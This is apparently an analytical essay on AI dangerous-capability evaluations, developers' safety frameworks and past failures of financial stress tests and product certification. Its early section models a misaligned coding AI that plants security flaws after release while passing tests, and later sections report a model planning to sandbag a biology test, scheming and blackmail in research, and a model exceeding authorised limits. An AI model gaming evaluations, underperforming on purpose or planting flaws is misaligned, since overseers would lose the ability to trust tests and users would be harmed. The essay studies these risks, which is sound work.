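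### When the model plays against the test

Good's theorem also assumes that choosing to test something doesn't change it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, citing work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, notes that this can fail in games, where more information can lower a player's expected value. Evaluation becomes such a game if the model adapts to the test.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from artificial evolution. Researchers did not want digital organisms to copy themselves too quickly, so they checked the rate of copying at particular times. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. They needed no intent to behave differently when tested, and neither did Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched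 to a cleaner mode.

Kovařík and colleagues then analyze an evaluation game in which a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no insecure code during them. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it prefers to plant security flaws once released.

Someone might assume that a misaligned AI plants a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Such an AI would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If an AI passed them all, the company could put the chance of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.

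But suppose the AI chooses how often to plant flaws. It can't tell tests from real use, and it gains 1 from each flaw it plants after release and nothing otherwise. If it plants a flaw with probability *p* each time, its expected gain is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1/1,001. The AI then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws among the 10,000 uses.

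A company that initially put the chance of misalignment at 50% should still put it at about 27% after a clean result. The simpler calculation would be wrong by a factor of several thousand. The tests are still useful because they catch the misaligned AI 63% of the time and force it to behave well on nearly every occasion. Running 10,000 tests instead would leave the misaligned AI's chance of passing at about 37%, but it would plant only about one flaw after release.

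The result is much worse if the AI sometimes gets a clue that it is in real use. Suppose this happens in 10% of real uses and never in a test. The AI's best plan is then to plant a flaw whenever it sees the clue and behave perfectly otherwise. It would pass every test, however many were run, and plant about 1,000 flaws in real use. An AI that always knew when it was being tested could plant a flaw in every real use.

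By contrast, if tests often contain clues that never appear in real use, an AI that sees no clue has reason to think it is in real use and may plant a flaw. Sometimes it will actually be in a test, so the company has a chance of catching it, and running more tests can raise that chance.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the version without clues, the AI's best choice would be never to plant a flaw if it valued a use in which it behaved well even a thousandth as much as one in which it planted a flaw. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying the model's conclusions directly to reality. They also discuss the objection that work on better tests creates a false sense of safety because tests will stop working on sufficiently advanced AI, and reply that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

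The game is about whether an AI will misbehave, but a model could hide a dangerous ability in much the same way. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that a high biology score would prevent its release. In its reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then reconsidered and gave the correct ones. A model that carried out such a plan would reduce the test's sensitivity to zero. In the worked example, a developer that still believed the sensitivity was 90% would release every model, and the value would fall to −5.

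### What critics and defenders of evaluations disagree about

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly about the sensitivity figure. They conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. If so, the developer in the example has no good grounds for believing that the test's sensitivity is 90% rather than 40%.

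Another criticism is that developers use null results to clear models that don't exist yet. They test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat a null result as permission to keep training for a while. But a dangerous ability might appear alongside its precursor, or after it but before the next test. Even a perfect test of the current model could then give false assurance about a later one.

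Barnett and Thiergart argue that policy should avoid a "false sense of security", but they don't measure how secure people feel. They still want developers to keep testing. They think alarming results can help people agree on when to act, and that developers should set their limits well below the level that would be safe if tests were reliable.

Gabriel Alfour argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that evaluations do harm by reversing the burden of proof. Since leading experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, he thinks companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. In his view, evaluators instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

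Whether an imperfect test is worse than no test depends on the default decision. If society would hold back untested models, and a system of evaluations persuades it to release the ones that pass, the poor test in the example lowers the value from 0 to −1.2. One commenter on the essay disputes this default, arguing that in common-law countries an activity is legal until lawmakers regulate it, so the public already has to make the case for restrictions. If so, the default is release, and the same test is worth +3.8.

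The reply is fairly convincing about how the law works now. Alfour could answer that evaluations help to keep the law that way, and he does argue that they draw effort away from passing regulation. How much this matters depends on how likely regulation was without them. Suppose that without evaluations, either a law passes that requires safeguards on every model (+2), or companies release untested models without safeguards (−5). Suppose also that relying on evaluations removes all chance of the law and leaves society with −1.2. Evaluations then do harm only if the law had more than a 54% chance of passing. For a law that banned release altogether, the threshold is 76%.

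Alfour is worried about extinction, though, and would put the loss far above 100. As the loss grows, the two figures fall towards 50% and 40%. The test prevents 40% of the harm, so a ban would need at least a 40% chance of passing to prevent as much. His argument therefore depends heavily on the chance that such a law would have passed, but he doesn't estimate it or name a bill that failed because lawmakers preferred evaluations.

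Several commenters predict the opposite, that evaluations make regulation more likely. They argue that lawmakers need a way to enforce limits on dangerous models, and that a law is easier to pass if organisations that can do the testing already exist. One commenter compares this with American drug regulation, which grew over decades before a 1962 law greatly strengthened the regulator's powers. The same commenter cites the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as existing regulation, and believes that evaluators' work helped get such laws passed. The commenter doesn't document that influence, so neither side has shown whether evaluations make regulation more or less likely.

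Alfour also complains that evaluators depend on AI companies for access to their models and in practice help with the companies' public relations. A commenter who thinks Alfour overstates his case adds that even a correct negative result can mislead, because someone who knows little about AI may hear that one model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe and stop worrying about later models.

Evaluations are valuable largely because they can raise an alarm, since the whole gain of 3.8 comes from the models that fail. Alfour writes that, as far as he knows, no external evaluation has led a company to block, delay or restrict a model. If that were true of all tests, the gain would be zero. But several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out danger.

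In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that people will get used to ignoring warnings. When OpenAI's o1 was still new, he observed that companies were publishing worrying evaluation results and releasing the models anyway. If the results had shown serious danger, he argues, evaluators should have demanded a halt. He believes they showed only where the technology was heading, so the dramatic coverage was overblown and sceptics will remember it when a more serious warning comes.

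In the example, a later test that detected 90% of dangerous models would be worth 8.55 to a society that releases by default, provided that people acted on its alarms. If years of ignored results had taught them to ignore alarms, the test would be worth nothing. Today's tests would have caused that loss even if today's models were harmless, and the loss doesn't appear in a calculation about a single release.

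There is some evidence that sceptics react as Leicht expects. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed one widely reported study, saying it is easy to steer a model towards a "headline-grabbing result". Aengus Lynch, who led research in which Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail, defended the method, saying he had wanted to educate people about the risks and the best way was to build as harmful a demonstration as possible. Sacks's reaction shows that an alarming result can meet with disbelief, but it does not show that repeated alarms have made officials less responsive.

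Leicht would like each set of results to come with a recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, is more pessimistic. She argues in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?* that no scientific result will replace advocacy, because the public and the law have too little experience of AI risks for the implications of findings to be obvious. Jim Babcock replies there that experts also use evaluations to keep track of what is happening. If he is right, a test that changes no release decision can still be valuable, because it may change what those experts work on or warn about next.

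## Do developers release models because a test found nothing?

Developers have sometimes cited a test that found no dangerous capability as a reason to release a model. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could download and run it. A company can't recall weights once people have copies, so before the release OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, and OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

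In October 2025, Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with weaker safeguards than its larger models had. It explained that its tests had found only a limited risk of the model helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's tests helped it decide whether to release the weights, while Anthropic's affected only which safeguards came with the model. The companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with safeguards.

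### What the frameworks allow

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit rule about null results. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and tracked levels for harm that is significant but less severe. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of them, Google deems the model to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to these harms, but this follows only if the assessment would have found those abilities if the model had them.

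Google also sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds give some protection against tests that slightly underestimate a model. But if a model reaches one and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. Google can also skip the full assessment for a new version of a model if general benchmarks and similar evidence suggest that it isn't much more capable. A general benchmark, however, may miss an improvement in one dangerous skill.

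OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works similarly. A model that reaches the High capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. If tests don't find High capability, OpenAI can therefore release the model without those safeguards. Anthropic has had no comparable rule since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The latest version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

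| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from a null result | Release without the safeguards required at High | Google deems the risk acceptable | Nothing automatic; Anthropic weighs it with other evidence |
| Elicitation promised | What the expected attackers could achieve | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computing | No specific standard in the current rules |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

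OpenAI makes the strongest promise about elicitation. It says it will test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available. Google says only that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". It acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing risk. It concludes that evaluations should be conservative, but doesn't say how large the safety margin should be.

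Many other companies promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on elicitation in only seven of 12 companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

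Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on how well they justified that their elicitation methods were thorough enough to match those of attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero. Seven companies scored 10% or less for explaining how later fine-tuning or better scaffolds could increase a model's abilities. Ten gave little or no attention to changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

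These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and companies may do more or less than that. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 2024 policy required testers to match the effort that attackers would probably make, but in the July 2026 version that standard appears only in the list of past changes.

The companies also differ in how clearly they identify who makes the decision. This matters when a test is doubtful, because the decision then depends a lot on who has to be convinced by it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, but leaders can decide without it. A committee of the board can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Google doesn't identify the people who decide, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's framework, criticises its thin governance section and its reliance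 on internal judgement.

### Results just below a threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

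Anthropic didn't rely entirely on that judgement. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for any new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. If the judgement was wrong, Anthropic had still done some of the work that the correct judgement would have required.

More worryingly, Anthropic had admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations from its first year under the policy lacked basic elicitation techniques. Testers had not always asked the model to reason step by step or chosen the best of several answers. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. At the time, it was releasing its models with its standard safeguards, which the policy allowed only if the models were below the thresholds for stronger safeguards.

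Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and nobody has shown that those models had a dangerous ability that it missed. But Anthropic was judging its own incomplete tests. It also found that testing every three months had left too little time for good elicitation, and it had finished one round three days late to improve the tests. It responded by extending the interval to six months, which gave testers more time but also meant that a missed ability could go unnoticed for longer.

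More recently, OpenAI relied on a null result when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol was High but not Critical. The model had failed to produce a complete exploit.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without safeguards adequate for its abilities. From October 2024, it also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold before treating it as below that threshold. A test result could therefore determine what Anthropic had to do.

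Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed most of that connection. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its test results, safeguards, likely threats and the benefits of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

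Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. If it has a clear lead over all its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until it can match them.

Both promises apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which roughly means that they could replace all its researchers or have doubled the pace of AI progress. A test showing that a less capable model could help people make biological weapons would not trigger either promise. But Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against biological misuse, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

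Since the change, a null result no longer gives Anthropic formal permission to go ahead, so a missed ability should matter less if Anthropic is frank in the Risk Report about the quality of the tests. But a correct warning is also less likely to stop Anthropic from going ahead.

Anthropic says it made the change because a company that paused alone might let competitors with weaker protections set the pace of development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments that "won't be followed in practice". The person who led the rewrite accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have understood the old policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that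 the change "broke promises that many people relied upon".

GovAI's argument is fairly convincing if Anthropic would have abandoned the old commitment as soon as it became hard to keep. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, and they have lost a simple way to check Anthropic's behaviour, since almost any test result is now compatible with almost any decision.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

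A developer that doubts a null result can apply stronger protections as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires these protections, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

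OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which it treated as High in hacking. Google applies the same idea to one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

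On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. After running more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level.

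All four models still went on sale, even Astra, whose Critical designation led to stronger safeguards and a gradual release starting with selected customers on 3 September. These companies have mostly responded to dangerous results by placing conditions on a release, and have mostly dropped some of those conditions when a test found nothing.

Precautionary designations are a sensible response to weak tests. In the earlier worked example, a developer did better to keep its safeguards after a null result unless the test detected at least 89% of dangerous models. But these designations help mainly when a model scores close to a threshold, because the developer has to suspect that the model might be dangerous. If poor elicitation produces a very low score, as it did when GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, the developer may not think the model is close enough to a threshold to need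 precautions.

Extra protection also costs money. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. That cost gives a company a reason to prefer a test that finds nothing, but there is no evidence that OpenAI weakened its tests to avoid it.

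### Models held back after a bad result

Developers have sometimes held back a release because of internal tests. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave its own account of the decision in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to each stage.

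This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a commercially valuable model when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capability evaluations, because the problem was how the model behaved, and OpenAI already knew that the Astra models were very capable. Tests of ability have had some effect too. When OpenAI first suspected that the original Astra might be Critical, it paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, after its researchers used the model to find serious flaws in widely used software.

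There is much less evidence that outside tests affect releases. Alfour's claim that no external evaluation has led a company to block, delay or restrict a model is hard to check, since companies can change their plans without explaining why. The closest thing to a counterexample is Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice may have changed little, because Anthropic had found related problems itself. The advice also concerned the model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

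Outside testers have had a clearer influence on safeguards. OpenAI says that AISI sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that it fixed some of those weaknesses. This is far less than blocking a model, but Alfour's claim would be too strong if it covered every change that external testing has led to.

The companies give outsiders little power. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies, and none received more than 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic's current policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports, but reviewers normally receive a report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Reviewers can criticise the decision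 publicly but cannot reverse it.

Another, less damning reason outside tests seldom block a release is that companies usually test a model themselves first and are unlikely to send outsiders a model they have already decided to shelve. The models that reach outside testers have therefore already passed the company's own tests. An outside test could still be valuable if it caught something the company had missed, but the finding would have to be serious enough to overturn a decision the company had nearly made.

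### What developers do without a test

Nobody can observe whether OpenAI would have released a given model without testing it. The closest evidence comes from models that companies released with little or no published testing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a technical report that included no dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI launched Grok 4, which it presented as the world's most capable model, but did not publish a safety report until August.

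A company that published no report may still have run tests. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before launch. But these companies were evidently willing to release a model before outsiders could see any results. Cohere also sells its models, although it scored zero for the rigour of its capability evaluations in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

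Competition makes this default more likely. Anthropic now says it can't commit to safeguards that its rivals might not adopt, and Google and OpenAI both allow themselves to consider how dangerous other companies' models already are. If these companies stopped testing, they would probably keep releasing models that customers access through company servers. So an imperfect test helps whenever it finds a danger and the company acts on it.

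Where a company already has strong protections, applying them by default may be safer than relying on a test. By the time it released Haiku 4.5, Anthropic was using ASL-3 protections for its larger models. It could have given Haiku the same protections without testing it, though this would have cost money and blocked some harmless requests. The test let Anthropic avoid both, but if it had missed a dangerous ability, users would have had a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably expect a smaller model to be less dangerous, but its decision depended on the sensitivity of its tests in a way that the Opus 4 release did not.

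OpenAI, at least, also seems to be more cautious by default about publishing weights. In 2019, it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months over worries about misuse. In July 2025, it delayed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, which suggests it would not have released the weights untested. If so, and if the tests missed a dangerous ability, the public is less safe than if OpenAI had run no tests and kept the weights private.

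## What happened elsewhere when failed systems had passed their tests?

Nobody has shown that an AI company caused a disaster by releasing a model after a test missed a dangerous ability. In older industries, regulators and private certifiers have approved systems that soon failed badly, and investigators have had time to work out why. A pass in these cases corresponds to a null result in an AI evaluation, because both mean the testers found no unacceptable danger.

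### A stress test that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support the American mortgage market, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in mid-2008. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a stress test to estimate whether they had enough capital to absorb their losses and survive ten bad years. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies passed in all 24 quarters, based on the figures they reported at the time. In September 2008, a little over two months after the last of those quarters, the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

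In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. The companies' regulator, OFHEO, had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Among those loans, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

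Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the true path of house prices, it predicted at the end of 2007 that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%. Refitting the model every quarter, with no other change, roughly halved its errors after 2006.

OFHEO's bad scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by almost 18%. It also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to go bad. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise but are more forgiving about the size of the fall, since the national index had never dropped so far. They add that a regulator could always invent a harsher scenario, and that making companies hold enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it was worth.

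They then worked out when each version of the test would have shown that expected losses on these mortgages exceeded the legal minimum capital for guaranteeing them:

| Version of the test | House prices assumed | When it would have raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | OFHEO's scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Original model | The fall that really happened | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
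| Model refitted every quarter | OFHEO's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with added data such as credit scores and local unemployment | OFHEO's scenario | Second quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with the added data | The fall that really happened | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Nobody in 2006 could have known the true path of prices, so the last row is a best case. The companies would have passed even this version of the test for most of the period, because it counted only loans they already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, on the reasonable ground that any assumption about them would be speculative.

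OFHEO had reasons for not updating the test. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to run the test, so it published every equation, and any change required formal rule-making. A change might also have angered two companies with powerful allies in Congress, which set OFHEO's budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full publication turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take on risks that the test measured badly.

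### The losses that Europe's bank tests left out

European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010, and 84 stayed above the pass mark. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), published by the committee of banking supervisors that coordinated the test, put the total capital shortfall at only €3.5 billion. The bad scenario assumed that the EU economy would not grow in 2010 and would shrink by 0.4% in 2011, though it had actually shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. The test did not cover liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due, and it marked down government bonds only if a bank held them for trading.

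Allied Irish Banks passed the EU's 2010 bank stress test with €352 million to spare and Bank of Ireland with €933 million, according to The Irish Times. The results came out on 23 July. By the end of November, both banks were waiting for rescue money from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010).

Some people doubted the results from the start. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that analysts had estimated a shortfall of up to €90 billion. CEBS itself warned against complacency, partly because governments had already put about €170 billion of capital into the banks. Ireland's financial regulator knew that the test needed strengthening for Ireland and applied harsher assumptions about property loans than the EU required, but it still overestimated the strengthened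 test. It described the test as set at "a severe stress level", according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*.

A new body, the European Banking Authority (EBA), coordinated the next test and published the results on 15 July 2011. Eight of the 90 banks in the published results fell below the pass mark. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ranked 13th safest. On 10 October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing.

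The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, later examined how the EBA had run the test. The banks had calculated their own results, and national supervisors had made the first checks. The EBA had 15 people to review the figures, four months to finish the whole exercise and no direct access to the banks. The test included no check of whether the banks' loans and other assets were worth the amounts recorded in their accounts.

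That omission explains the case of Bankia, a Spanish bank that narrowly passed. Spain nationalised it in May 2012, and the bank asked for €19 billion. It revised its 2011 accounts from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. A harsher recession in the scenario might have made Bankia fail the test, but it would not have corrected the false figures the calculation started from.

Dexia's main problem was its holdings of government debt. In its reply to the auditors, the EBA said it couldn't mark that debt down without contradicting statements by EU governments. The scenario therefore left out a serious risk for political reasons. But the EBA had published the banks' holdings, and it pointed out that anyone who valued Dexia's bonds at market prices could have seen how weak the bank was.

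Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission blamed a deterioration in debt markets since July. The markets had deteriorated, but stress tests are meant to show whether a bank can survive such a deterioration.

### Certificates that relied on the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically.

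Boeing assumed that pilots who knew nothing about MCAS would still deal with a malfunction. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this among the mistakes the committee's investigation identified, along with pressure to keep to the production schedule. The FAA also let Boeing employees carry out some certification tasks on its behalf. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

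The committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, which blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Independent testers alone might not have prevented these failures. The committee found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, and that Boeing had dismissed or poorly handled internal concerns about MCAS.

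The certifier of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) never tested the product. PIP filled its implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper than medical silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), before the French regulator suspended their sale on 29 March 2010.

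TÜV Rheinland, a German company, had certified PIP's quality management system, meaning its procedures for making and checking implants. In its statement *PIP breast implants*, TÜV Rheinland says that EU rules required this, that it never tested the implants themselves, and that PIP deceived it for years. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland has defended its work by pointing to 10,000 pages of documents and more than a dozen site visits, according to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*. Another dozen visits of the same kind might also have found nothing, just as a tester learns little from running a weak AI evaluation 1,000 times.

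The harm was less severe than many patients had feared. According to RAPS, a British review found that the implants ruptured up to twice as often as similar devices but found no sign of a long-term threat to health.

The shortest interval between a pass and a disaster was at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. The Italian company RINA certified it under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, on 20 August 2012. A fire on 11 September killed more than 250 workers. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had visited the factory and that the certificate covered health and safety. Many of the dead had been trapped behind locked exit doors, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.

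A Karachi court later ruled that the fire was arson. Inspectors could hardly have predicted that, but a safety inspection should establish whether workers can get out, however a fire starts. The evidence about this inspection comes mainly from journalists, campaigners and the organisation behind the standard, so it is weaker than the evidence about the banks. It doesn't settle whether the doors were locked when the inspectors came. If the factory unlocked them for the visit, the inspectors didn't see the conditions workers faced in the fire.

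### Did passing make anyone take more risk?

In some of these cases, passing the test allowed people to do something dangerous. In others, the danger already existed and the test missed it.

| Case | Main reasons the test missed the danger | Effect of the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Parameters never updated, a mild scenario, and riskier loans added after each test | Mostly a missed warning |
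| Irish banks, 2010 | A mild scenario and no test of liquidity | Mostly a missed warning, perhaps with a delay in raising capital |
| Dexia and Bankia, 2011 | No markdown of some government debt, no check of assets, and results calculated by the banks | A missed warning, although the test made other banks safer |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Optimistic assumptions about pilots, and certification work done by Boeing | Allowed the plane to carry passengers |
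| PIP implants | No test of the product, and fraud by the manufacturer | Allowed PIP to sell the implants |
| Ali Enterprises | An inspection that did not ensure usable exits | Disputed |

Airlines could not have flown passengers in the 737 MAX without the FAA's approval, and PIP could not have sold its implants in the EU without a certificate, so a mistaken pass directly exposed people to harm. This resembles the earlier example in which a developer would have held back an untested model. The two cases show the harm a mistaken approval can do under a strict rule, but they can't show that people would be safer without the rule. If governments abolished certification, companies might sell products that certifiers now stop.

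The law that required a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also set a minimum level of capital that applied regardless of the result. Between 2003 and 2007, Freddie Mac's minimum was between 3% and 4.5% of its assets, and the stress test never required as much as 2%. Removing only the test would therefore not have changed how much capital the companies had to hold. Passing may still have discouraged them from improving their own risk management, as Frame and colleagues suggest. Investors had less reason to rely on the result, because they expected the government to rescue the companies anyway.

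The Irish banks' losses came from property loans they had already made, so the 2010 test didn't cause the losses. But it did reassure some investors, and Allied Irish Banks' shares rose by as much as 5.4% after the results. The 2011 test gave people false assurance about Dexia, but it also seems to have made other banks safer before anyone saw the results. The EBA says banks raised €50 billion of capital in advance so that they would pass.

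The Ali Enterprises factory had held its certificate for only three weeks, so the certificate can't explain much of what the factory's owners or its main customer, the German retailer KiK, had done. But campaigners argue in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* that it left both with no incentive to improve safety.

Earlier inspections are a more likely influence. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says that an independent company audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left, and that KiK then placed its orders in "good faith". KiK had an obvious motive to say this after the fire, but no other customer in these cases says as clearly that it relied on a passed audit.

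### A stress test that restored confidence

Stress tests misled people about Dexia and Freddie Mac, but they can also be informative. In early 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest American banking companies and found ten of them short of capital, by about $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten then raised enough from investors. Many economists later credited the test with reducing uncertainty about the banks.

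The American regulators had several advantages over the EBA. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York alone had about 200 staff working on the test, compared with the EBA's 15. The US Treasury had also promised to provide capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money itself. Frame and colleagues consider this backstop critical to the test's success. The backstop probably also made it easier for regulators to be honest, since they could announce a large shortfall without leaving people to wonder who would fill it. The EU had no such backstop in 2011, so reporting shortfalls as frankly might have started a panic.

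The American test coincided with other rescue measures, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test. A promise of public money would probably have calmed investors even without a test. But investors learned from the published results which banks needed capital and how much, which they could not have learned from a general promise.

### The passes that nobody investigates

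This section includes only systems that failed after passing their tests. Investigators rarely write long reports about banks that passed and survived, or planes that never crashed, so counting well-known failures doesn't show how often a pass misleads people.

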